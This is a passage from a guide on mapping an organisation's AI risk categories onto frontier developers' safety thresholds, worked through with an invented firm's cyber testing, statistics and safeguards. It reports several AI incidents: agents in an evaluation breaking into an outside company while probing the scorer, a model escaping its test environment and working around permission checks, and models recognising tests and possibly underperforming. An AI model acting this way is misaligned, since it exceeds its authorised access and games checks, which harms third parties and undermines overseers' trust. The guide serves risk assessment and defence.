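In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody had authorised the intrusion, which affected a company outside the test. It would have been just as serious if none of the agents had been able to replicate. But a replication threshold such as Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level wouldn't have covered it, because that level concerned a model's ability to gather resources and sustain copies of itself. The incident belongs under acting outside instructions and, for as long as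 OpenAI didn't know about it, partly under escape from control.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports smaller incidents of the same type. During outside testing, the model got past the limits of its test environment and read files it had no permission to see, which Anthropic rated low in severity. In internal use, it occasionally worked around permission checks. Anthropic found this behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no goal of its own. That rate is low for a single user, but at exactly 0.01%, a firm whose agents produced 200,000 responses a month would see about 20 cases.

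The firm with the server agent should therefore split its "autonomy" category into four rows. Its replication row can read "no current threshold at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind; OpenAI treats it as a research category", followed by the firm's own definition and test result. The firm may mark the research automation row "not applicable". The row for acting outside instructions will usually need the most detail, because it covers what the agent might do with the access it already has, and Anthropic's nearest threshold is limited to sabotage that could contribute to a global catastrophe. The firm would want to know if the agent read an employee's salary file without permission, even though that would be far below Anthropic's threshold.

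## From a mapped category to tests, triggers and safeguards

An organisation with a finished mapping knows which published thresholds its categories resemble, but it still has to decide what to test and how to act on the results. Larkfield, an invented example, is a firm of 60 employees that sells an AI assistant to research institutes and hospitals. Laboratory staff use the assistant to plan experiments and look up procedures, and IT staff use it to read logs and to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Larkfield made the assistant by fine-tuning an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The developer of the original model reported that the model had not reached a cyber threshold worded like OpenAI's "High".

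### The firm's mapping

Larkfield compares its five categories with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's. The first two categories concern the fine-tuned model with its refusals removed, and the other three concern the deployed system.

| In-house category | What counts | Published threshold | The category is | The firm's own trigger or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology and chemistry | Any usable step towards making or releasing a harmful biological agent or toxic chemical | OpenAI, "High"; Anthropic, known weapons | Broader | Review by an outside specialist before every release |
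| Dangerous biology and chemistry | As above | OpenAI, "Critical"; Anthropic, novel weapons | Broader, but the firm has no test that could settle the matter | As above |
| Intrusion and malware | Any usable help with an attack on a computer system, whether the model acts or advises | OpenAI, "High" and "Critical"; Anthropic has no threshold | Broader than both of OpenAI's | Any complete break-in during 59 test runs |
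| Agents exceeding permissions | Any use of data, accounts or commands that the customer hasn't allowed | Anthropic, misaligned AI systems; OpenAI has no threshold | Overlapping | No case in 300 test tasks |
| Fraud | Any usable message or plan for cheating someone out of money | None | Unmapped | No case in 300 test requests |
| Leaks of personal data | Any disclosure of a person's details to someone who may not see them | None | Unmapped | No case in 600 test attempts |

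As in the earlier chemistry example, the category is so broad that a capable model will almost always give some help that counts. Larkfield therefore needs a second test for intrusion, closer to OpenAI's wording.

Larkfield needs outside help with biology and chemistry from the start. METR's template for developers below the frontier allows cheap screening only if a model has had no special training on chemical or biological data, and Larkfield trained its model on laboratory procedures.

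If a customer's contract refers to California's law or the EU Code, the intrusion category also needs a row for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The framework describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier for malicious actors to attempt or by greatly increasing their impact.

Fraud and leaks of personal data have no counterpart in either policy, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has no heading for them either. Its misuse headings are CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's criteria may explain why developers leave such harms out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A forged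 invoice isn't severe in this sense, and neither is a leak of 40 patients' records, although Larkfield could lose its hospital customers over it. The firm sets its limits for these two categories from its contracts, data protection law and past complaints, and it shouldn't stretch a published threshold to cover them.

### Which configuration to test

Larkfield could test the original model, the fine-tuned model or the system as deployed, and the results would answer different questions.

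| Configuration | Question it answers | Use in the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, refusals removed | What could the model do before Larkfield changed it? | Measures the effect of fine-tuning; checks the developer's finding |
| Fine-tuned model, refusals removed, with the product's tools | What could someone do with the model after getting past the safeguards? | Comparison with capability thresholds |
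| System as deployed, used through an ordinary account | How much of that ability can a customer's staff reach? | Tests of safeguards; the firm's own limits |

If the firm can run only one capability test, it should test the fine-tuned model with its tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on how developers test for dangerous abilities, advises them to assess the model they intend to release or one very similar to it. It also recommends keeping a version with reduced refusals only for testing, since people with few resources can often get round refusals. Some developers test an earlier snapshot of a model and then use automated measurements to check that later training hasn't changed it much, but the Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far. If Larkfield tests in March and trains the model further in April, it can't assume the March result still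 holds.

The tools belong in the test because much of a model's cyber ability depends on them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* assesses how far the model, "if integrated into an AI system", could reduce the cost of high-impact cyberattacks. OpenAI likewise described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". Testing Larkfield's model on written questions without its tools would probably understate what the product can do.

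A low score for the fine-tuned model doesn't prove the original is equally weak, because training on laboratory procedures can make a model worse at other things. That matters little for Larkfield's own product, but the firm shouldn't publish its result as a finding about the original model.

### When a developer's finding stops applying

A developer's finding of "not reached" applies to the specific weights, tools and kind of user it tested, and to one version of the threshold. Larkfield can rely on the finding only as far as its own product matches those conditions.

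| Change | What happens to the finding | What Larkfield needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | It no longer covers the weights in use | A comparison with the original model, then a harder test if the scores have risen |
| New tools | It no longer covers what the model can do with them | A test with the tools connected |
| Removed filters | It still holds if the developer tested the bare model, but not if the filters were on | The developer's description of its test; a new test of the safeguards |
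| New users | It may concern people with other skills or equipment | A new threat model, and perhaps a new uplift test |

Fine-tuning is the least clear-cut of these changes. Some developers fine-tune a test version of their model for the dangerous ability, to see what a determined attacker could get it to do. If the original developer did this and the model still fell well short of the threshold, a modest amount of training on IT manuals is unlikely to take it over. Larkfield has no such reassurance if the developer tested only the ordinary version, so it should ask how hard the developer tried to elicit the ability.

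Filters are a problem because downloaded models often come without them. The Forum describes two ways to conclude from a comparison that a new model's risk is acceptable. Either the new model is less capable than one that was safe without safeguards, or it is about as capable as one that specific safeguards made safe and it gets similar safeguards. If the original developer's judgement depended on a filter in its hosted service, Larkfield can use the second argument only if it runs a comparable filter.

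A change of users can undermine the finding even if the model stays the same. The organisers of a typical uplift study provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, and the Forum points out that a real attacker might have to manage without this help. Developers sometimes take reassurance from that difficulty, but much of it doesn't apply to Larkfield's laboratory users, who already have a bench, suppliers and training.

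A finding also goes out of date even if the product doesn't change, because people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a released model. The Forum therefore suggests treating results as valid for a limited time. However, Larkfield should assume that a finding of "reached" still holds after any of the four changes until it has good evidence that its own version lacks the ability.

### Precursor abilities

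To design a cheap test for intrusion, Larkfield needs to know which simpler abilities a model must have before it can break into a network. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) calls these "precursory capabilities". He proposes a standard list of them for each dangerous ability, to replace developers' differing and loosely worded thresholds. Each precursor could then serve as an earlier red line, and outsiders could more easily check whether a model had crossed it.

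As with other easy tests, Larkfield learns much only when the model fails, because a model that can't keep track of a goal over many steps can't complete a long intrusion by itself.

Pistillo illustrates the idea with scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, but gives no list for cyberattack. Larkfield so writes a short one: interpreting what its tools report, recognising a known weakness, keeping to a plan over dozens of steps, and recovering when a step fails. It then crosses out anything that a tool or a person could supply. A model that can't recognise known weaknesses could still use a scanner that lists them, so this skill isn't a true precursor for an assistant with a scanner. The Forum similarly warns that two models with different weaknesses may together get past an obstacle that stops either one alone.

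Pistillo also gives objections to his proposal. Experts may disagree about which abilities are necessary, new ones may appear faster than anyone can list them, and an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. It might also be easier to agree on what a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance" means. He replies that developers could use the Frontier Model Forum to begin with the parts they agree on, and leave standards bodies to complete the list.

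The objection about time is strong for cyberattack, where three years covers many generations of models. But the proposal is useful to a small firm even without a standard, because a simple ability takes much less work to test than a complete attack. Its weak point is the claim that an attack is "impossible" without the precursor, so Larkfield should have a specialist look for ways round a missing precursor before relying on it.

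### The screening test

METR's template lists public benchmarks for the preliminary test, with blanks for the scores that would trigger fuller evaluations. For cyberattack, it suggests eyeballvul, which tests how well a model finds flaws in software, or the hacking exercises in Cybench.

The reference scores printed beside the blanks are now mainly of historical interest. For eyeballvul, they are 14.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 13.1% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. Scores can go out of date within months. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A firm that set a 50% limit in August, expecting it to last for years, would have needed the next test within three months.

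Larkfield uses 60 exercises it has never published, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It sets the limit at 24 correct solutions (40%) before the test begins. It gives the original and fine-tuned versions of the model the same prompts, tools and time, and checks whether any failures were really refusals. The original model solves 21 exercises (35%) and the fine-tuned model solves 33 (55%).

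The difference is 20 percentage points (95% range roughly 3 to 37), so fine-tuning probably increased the model's ability, though perhaps only slightly. In any case, the fine-tuned model is over the limit, so Larkfield needs a harder test.

According to the Forum, developers can complete this kind of comparison within days. Testing for specific obstacles to an attack takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and simulating a large part of an attack takes the most resources.

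### The harder test and what ten runs can show

For the harder test, Larkfield hires a security company with an isolated laboratory. The company builds small networks like those of Larkfield's customers, with all updates installed and two-factor authentication at login. Unlike in the UK simulations described earlier, the model starts outside the network. A run counts as a success only if the model reaches a marked file without human help. Isolation protects other people's computers during the test. OpenAI took similar precautions with Astra and, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), planned to give outside testers security guidance.

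In the first ten runs, the model never succeeds. It would be wrong to write "cannot break in", because a model that sometimes succeeds can also fail ten times in a row. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

So at 95% confidence, Larkfield can rule out only success rates above about 26%. To bring this limit below 5%, it needs 59 runs without a success, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For larger numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit. The firm's other limits come from this rule, which gives about 1% for 300 clean attempts and about 0.5% for 600.

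A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Ten test runs are too few to detect such a model reliably, because it would fail all ten about 60% of the time.

Larkfield pays for another 49 runs, spread across several networks, because 59 failures on one network would show little about any other. The model fails every time. The firm records a success rate below 5% for networks of this kind, with the tools the model had at the time.

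Some months later, Larkfield wants to add a vulnerability scanner and let the assistant run commands on customers' servers. Its own rules require a new test when tools are added. This time the model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally unusual. Reporting only that the model succeeds 30% of the time would therefore suggest far more precision than ten runs can provide.

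The new tools do seem to be responsible for the change. If they had made no difference, the chance of all three successes falling in the last ten of the 69 runs would be about 1 in 440. If Larkfield had done only ten runs before adding the tools, that chance would have been about 1 in 10, and luck would have been a reasonable explanation. The 49 extra runs, which all failed and looked wasteful at the time, allow the firm to interpret the later result.

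Even 59 runs are too few for rare events. To show that an agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, a firm would need about 30,000 responses with no violations. For a problem that rare, Larkfield has to rely on its logs as well as its tests.

### Setting the alert level

An alert level should be low enough that the model is unlikely to pass the published threshold before the next test. METR's template suggests publishing two kinds of figure. An "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. A score between the two isn't enough on its own to tell whether the model has the ability.

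For intrusion, Larkfield sets the early warning, which is its alert level, at one complete break-in in 59 runs, and the indicator at success in half of all runs against a well-protected network. The result of 3 in 10 lies between them, but its interval includes 50%, so the firm can't rule out that the model has reached the indicator.

Nobody has a reliable formula for how far an alert level should be from the threshold. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in training scale. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its techniques couldn't predict it confidently. A small firm will have to rely on judgement too. Larkfield chose a strict alert level because it would rather spend a few days of a specialist's time on a false alarm than miss a warning and risk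 a customer losing its network.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reached Google's alert threshold for cyber but not the critical capability level, according to Google's disclosure as reported in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' documents.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes its early-warning tests as one part of a wider assessment that also includes a full analysis of the model's abilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added "Tracked Capability Levels" below the critical levels in some areas. A mapping to Google DeepMind should therefore state whether each entry refers to an alert, a tracked level or a critical level.

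### Expert review

Once the model passes the alert level, Larkfield gives the records of all ten runs to a specialist who had no part in building the product. She checks whether the test was too easy, for example because someone left a password in a file. She also checks whether the model failed for reasons that an attacker could easily fix, such as a poor prompt or a broken tool.

Even developers with large testing teams make mistakes of the second kind. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. METR's template allows a developer to call a task "robustly not doable" only after the sort of effort that an attacker with the full weights might make, including fine-tuning the model for the harmful task, connecting the most helpful tools and trying several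 agents together.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The Forum's report did not yet regard deliberate underperformance by models acting on their own as a significant risk, but it noted that some developers had begun to check for it. The CBRN assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a separate section on the subject. The commentator thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this model recognised tests much more often than its predecessor, but that evidence on how much this affected the results was mixed. Larkfield's reviewer looks for remarks by the model about being tested and for failures on steps that it managed easily elsewhere.

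She finds that all three break-ins were genuine. In four of the seven failures, the model ran out of time while its plan was still working, so it would probably succeed more often with more time. She considers the networks reasonably hardened, though small.

The harder test covers only part of what counts under OpenAI's "High", so a success on a suitable target is evidence that the model has reached the threshold. The reviewer isn't certain that three runs on small networks are enough, so she reports that she can't rule out the threshold, and Larkfield makes a precautionary designation. Much larger companies reach similar conclusions. For example, thezvi writes that Google's summary for Argon "cannot rule out various thresholds".

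The entry in the mapping reads:

As a precaution, Larkfield treats its fine-tuned model, when equipped with the scanner and command tool, as having reached OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold (Preparedness Framework, version 2). With these tools, and with its refusals removed, the model completed 3 of 10 intrusions (95% interval 7% to 65%). Without the tools, it completed none of 59.

### Choosing safeguards the firm controls

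Larkfield can't adopt all of OpenAI's response to "High", and some of it would achieve little. For example, protecting the weights of an open-weight model keeps only the firm's own changes secret, since anyone can download the original. METR's template suggests that a developer ask whether a model would help attackers out of proportion to the help it gives defenders. If so, the developer should consider stronger protection of the weights, stricter model behaviour or release to verified users only. Larkfield's IT customers need the scanner to find and repair flaws, so the firm decides to keep offering it to them under tighter conditions.

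| Control | What Larkfield does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Keeps the earlier version available and won't adopt a stronger one without testing it | Doesn't affect copies of the original elsewhere |
| Tool permissions | Gives laboratory staff neither tool; limits the scanner to systems the customer has registered | A customer may register the wrong system |
| User vetting | Gives the tools only to named IT staff whose employer confirms their role | Someone may steal an account or misuse a genuine one |
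| Human approval | Requires a second person to approve any command that changes a server | People get used to clicking "approve" |
| Logging | Records every command and reviews unusual ones daily | Often finds misuse only after it has begun |
| Withdrawal | Can switch off a tool, an account or the whole product | Works only because Larkfield runs the servers |

Taking the tools away from laboratory staff is the easiest of these measures, and it doesn't inconvenience them because they had no use for the tools. If the weights haven't changed, it also returns their version of the product to the configuration that failed all 59 runs. The earlier result then applies again to what those staff can do through the product, but not to what someone could do by stealing the weights and adding tools.

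The arithmetic of repeated attempts also helps in designing safeguards. If a filter misses 5% of forbidden requests, a user who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If Larkfield suspends an account after three blocked requests, that chance falls to about 14%. A modest limit on attempts may therefore do more good than an expensive improvement to the filter, as long as vetting prevents the same person from opening new accounts.

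In 2024, Anthropic described its planned safeguards as four layers: access controls for different groups of users, real-time filters, slower monitoring, and a rapid response when someone gets past the other three. Larkfield can use a simple version of each. After installing them, it asks testers with ordinary accounts to try to misuse the deployed system. Their results show whether the safeguards work, but don't change the capability finding.

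The right mix of safeguards depends on how a category causes harm. Tool permissions and human approval suit intrusion and agents exceeding permissions, because the harm comes from something the assistant does. In biology and fraud, the harm may come from the text of an answer, which the user has already read before anyone could reject a command. For those categories Larkfield relies more on filters, vetting, logs and the choice of model. For leaks of personal data, the most effective measure is to stop the assistant from opening records that the person asking has no right to see.

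### Who decides, what to record and when to test again

The people who test a product shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether to sell it, particularly if they also built it. The Forum recommends separating the assessment team from the development team, and giving the final decision to someone who can stop a release and is formally responsible for the remaining risk. Under METR's template, one named person must ensure that evaluations take place, that they include a serious effort at elicitation, and that safeguards keep pace. The template also provides for a yearly outside audit and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously.

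In a firm of 60 people, this can be quite simple. Larkfield's head of security runs the tests, the outside specialist reviews them, and the managing director decides. The head of product can argue for a release but can't approve it. Any tester may switch off a tool immediately, but only the managing director may switch it back on. If the review isn't finished within four weeks, the new tool stays off. Larkfield took the four-week limit from METR's template, which requires a developer to halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities.

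Pistillo's second proposal helps the managing director see what she is approving. He wants developers to justify their decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Before Larkfield added the tools, it argued that the model could not break into such networks. After the new test, it must argue instead that its controls would stop the model from doing so. If neither argument holds up, the firm shouldn't release the tools.

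For each decision, Larkfield records:

- the exact weights, tools, prompts and filters it tested, and the date;
- the limit it set before the test, and any later change with the reason;
- the number of runs and successes, the interval, and what counted as a success;
- the reviewer's findings, including any disagreement with the testers;
- the decision, who made it, and the safeguards it depends on;
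- the date on which the result expires.

Setting the limit beforehand matters because a team that has already seen 33 correct solutions may be tempted to decide that 35 was the sensible limit all along. One drawback, the Forum notes, is that testers often discover problems with a new method only while using it. Larkfield therefore allows changes to the plan but keeps the original in the record.

The four changes that can end a developer's finding also trigger a review of Larkfield's own results. Larkfield also retests after a serious incident, when someone publishes a much better way of drawing out a model's abilities (elicitation), and every six months. METR's template uses the same interval, and Anthropic switched to it from three months in 2024, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. Because cyber scores have risen quickly, Larkfield runs the screening test every month.

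The other trigger in METR's template, a fourfold increase in effective training computation, won't help Larkfield. Fine-tuning may add less than 1% to the original model's training computation, and connecting a scanner adds none, yet connecting the scanner raised the number of break-ins from zero to three. A firm that adapts other people's models should base its triggers on the changes it makes.

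A revised threshold requires a new comparison but not always a new test. When OpenAI publishes its planned revision of the Preparedness Framework, Larkfield will compare the new wording with the record of the ten runs. If "High" still concerns complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, Larkfield can keep the old result and record it under the new version number. If OpenAI also requires the model to avoid detection, Larkfield will have to test again, because nobody monitored its networks for intruders during those runs.

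## How thresholds written for frontier developers mislead other organisations

A frontier developer writes a capability threshold to help it decide whether to train, release or restrict its own model. Another organisation that uses the threshold for a different purpose can copy the definition correctly and still make a bad decision. Developers avoid part of this problem by writing more than one document, as OpenAI (2026) did with its separate framework for legal requirements. An organisation that borrows their thresholds is more likely to use a single spreadsheet for all purposes, so six errors are easy to make.

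### Harms too small for the threshold

Developers deliberately set most of their thresholds high. If thresholds covered every harm, models would cross them constantly, and the developer might miss the rare model that could contribute to mass deaths. Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most and is "not designed to be comprehensive".

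An organisation that borrows a frontier developer's thresholds is wrong to read "below the threshold" as "safe enough for us". If a wholesaler with $4 million in reserves lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and fraudsters get the agent to pay $4 million in forged invoices, the wholesaler is ruined. Yet the loss is only 1/250 of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Similarly, a swimming-pool company whose AI assistant gives bad advice on mixing chemicals could injure three customers without coming near any CBRN threshold.

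An organisation has probably made this error if its mapping has no trigger for anything between a customer complaint and a mass-casualty attack. Another sign is that the people who handle its insurance claims don't recognise any of the harms listed. To correct the error, the organisation should list the events whose losses it couldn't absorb, set a trigger for each, and only then look for matching published thresholds. Many of these events will have no match, as was the case for fraud and personal data in Larkfield's mapping.

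Gaps in a developer's list of thresholds can also mislead. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, guesses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic may have dropped it because its models would pass every test. If he is right, the threshold is missing because the models are strong at cyberattack, and an organisation that borrowed the list would be wrong to find the gap reassuring.

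### Responses only a developer can make

The responses that developers attach to their thresholds suit a company with model weights, computing clusters and a release schedule. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

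Some organisations copy frontier developers' measures into their own policies. A firm that rents a model over the internet might promise to "secure the weights and pause training" if the model reaches a threshold, although it holds no weights and trains nothing. Others see that they can't take these measures and wrongly conclude that the threshold requires nothing of them. An organisation can check for both errors by asking who would carry out each response and how long it took them in the last rehearsal. If nobody can answer, the organisation has no workable response.

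A better approach is to ask what the developer's measure prevents, then look for a measure the organisation controls that would prevent the same thing.

| Developer's measure | What it prevents | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Outsiders using the model without its safeguards | Protect accounts and access keys, especially those with relaxed filters |
| Pausing training | Ability growing faster than safeguards | Stay on the tested version and connect no new tools |
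| Holding back a release | Users getting a system that nobody has tested enough | Limit a new version to a small trial group |
| Training without live internet access | An agent reaching other people's systems | Let the agent connect only to a short list of addresses |

The second of these works only while the supplier keeps the old version running, so the customer should ask for a notice period in its contract. The customer should also plan for the supplier's own response. For example, a customer that had planned around GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to stay on an older model, with no release date for the new one.

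### Findings that depend on competitors

Anthropic gives competition as the reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy therefore contains three commitments that depend on what other companies do.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have | What it commits to |
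|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | A "highly capable" model, now or imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
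| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the automated research threshold, so Anthropic's determination of November 2026 may mean that the first two commitments now apply. That determination rested on models the company expects to build, but the words "will imminently develop" could cover one of them. According to Zinner, Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications".

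The first commitment may not bind Anthropic. Mathur reports Amodei's remark that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence of a lasting lead when the gap is that small. Its policy also expressly allows it to delay for other reasons, and the postponement to January seems to be an example.

OpenAI's provision instead lets the company change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when it was new. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to relax its requirements quietly, but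 OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. If a contract requires "the safeguards OpenAI applies at High", those safeguards could become weaker after a release by a company that neither party deals with.

Meta's older framework had a third version of this dependence: it tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to a harmful outcome. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an outcome-based threshold and sees it as a way to deal with abilities that have both good and harmful uses. Suppose that in March a model enables a scenario that no other tool makes possible, and in June another company gives away an equally capable model. The first model's abilities haven't changed, but it is no longer unique and may lose its "Critical" rating. A firm that uses it and relaxes its safeguards in response becomes less safe.

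Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems pose anyway. It has set conditions for using this argument that most organisations borrowing frontier developers' thresholds don't have. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly on these grounds, its risk report must compare its models with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report.

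The argument can also fail when several companies use it at once. Suppose three companies offer equally good models, and criminals with access to any of them commit 200 more frauds a year than they would with none. If one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to another, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing. The three companies' marginal figures therefore add up to zero, even though withdrawing all three models would prevent 200 frauds a year.

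An organisation should suspect this error if a finding changes while the model, tools and users stay the same, or if the saved wording contains "comparable", "uniquely" or "other developers". It should use the separate column for other products only as information and base its safeguards on the comparison with a fixed baseline, because a mistake by a hospital's assistant harms a patient just as much if another chatbot would have made it too.

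### What "cannot rule out" means

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model had reached its CBRN threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. In July 2025, also as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in that area.

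These designations let a developer apply safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its quick tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. More powerful models were available before longer studies produced results.

An organisation that borrows a frontier developer's threshold can infer that the developer saw a real possibility that the model had the ability, and chose to apply the corresponding safeguards. This does not establish whether the model has the ability, how much uplift it gives, or whether the ability first appeared in that release.

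A designation also partly reflects how cautious the developer is. Suppose one company designates every model it thinks is at least 10% likely to have the ability, while another waits until the chance is 90%. If both judge the chances well, perhaps only two of 20 models designated by the first company have the ability, compared with at least 18 of 20 for the second. Developers don't publish such figures, so a chart that counted designations could make the more careful company look more dangerous.

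Under a precautionary rule, ruling out a capability threshold is often more informative than applying the stricter standard. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but under its lower ASL-2 standard, because it could still rule out that Sonnet had reached the threshold. Opus's designation meant only that Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus, so the finding about Sonnet was the stronger claim, at least for the version tested and the methods available then.

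Organisations that mistake a precautionary designation for a confirmed capability usually write "has" or "can" in their mapping where the developer wrote "treat as" or "cannot rule out". The opposite error is to dismiss a designation as "only precautionary", when the developer may soon confirm the capability. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" for Astra in less than four weeks.

The mapping should therefore distinguish between "ruled out", "not ruled out" and "confirmed". The organisation can treat "not ruled out" like "confirmed" when choosing safeguards, but shouldn't when telling an insurer, a customer or the press how large the risk is.

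### "High" and "Critical" at three companies

Developers choose level names for their own staff, who know which decision follows from each level. To people outside the company, the names look like points on a common scale. The table uses version 2 of OpenAI's framework and the 2025 frameworks from Meta and Microsoft. Meta has since replaced its 2025 framework.

| | OpenAI | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
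| What the level describes | The model's ability | The risk of the model in a planned release | The model's ability in each area the company tracks |
| "High" | The model could make existing routes to severe harm easier | The model gives significant uplift but doesn't enable a whole scenario | The third of four levels |
| "Critical" | The model could open new routes to severe harm | The model would uniquely enable a scenario | The highest of four levels |
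| Response to "High" | Safeguards before release | No release until the risk is lower | Further review and safeguards before release |
| Response to "Critical" | Safeguards during development too | Stop development | Further review and safeguards before release |

OpenAI has also changed what "High" means in its own framework. The first version had four levels, from "Low" to "Critical", and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "Medium" or lower after safeguards. Version 2 has only "High" and "Critical", and applies them to what a model can do, without counting safeguards. Many of the models OpenAI now sells are rated "High", a score that ruled out release under the first version.

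Suppose a city council writes into a tender that it will accept no model rated "High" or above. This rule excludes the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI rates "High" in cybersecurity. It wouldn't have excluded any model Meta released under its older framework, since Meta wouldn't release a model while it rated the risk "High". A supplier that doesn't rate its models would also qualify. The council meant to choose a safer product, but its rule mainly favours suppliers that don't publish ratings of this kind.

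Any level name given without a company and version number is a sign of this error. The council could instead describe the ability that concerns it and ask every bidder for evidence about that ability and the product's safeguards. An organisation should give its own levels names that no developer uses.

### Refusal rates as a measure of ability

xAI's August 2025 framework sets a limit of fewer than one answer for every twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limit serves a reasonable purpose for a product on sale because it measures how often the safeguards fail on those questions, but for the same reason it is an error to enter it in the capability column. xAI may have replaced this text since, so anyone using the figure should first check the current framework.

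Refusals can change substantially when a supplier adjusts its filters, as happened with Fable, Anthropic's more strictly filtered version of Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

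These claims are compatible. Suppose that of every 10,000 requests, the old filters blocked 10 harmful and 90 harmless ones. If the new filters block the same 10 harmful requests and only 35 harmless ones, the total falls from 100 to 45, or by 55%, with no loss of protection. But those 45 could also be two harmful requests and 43 harmless ones. A customer who sees only the totals can't tell which has happened, or what the model could do without the filters.

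When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic provides an answer from another model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. A customer who tests Fable on biology questions may therefore be grading answers from Opus 5 without realising it.

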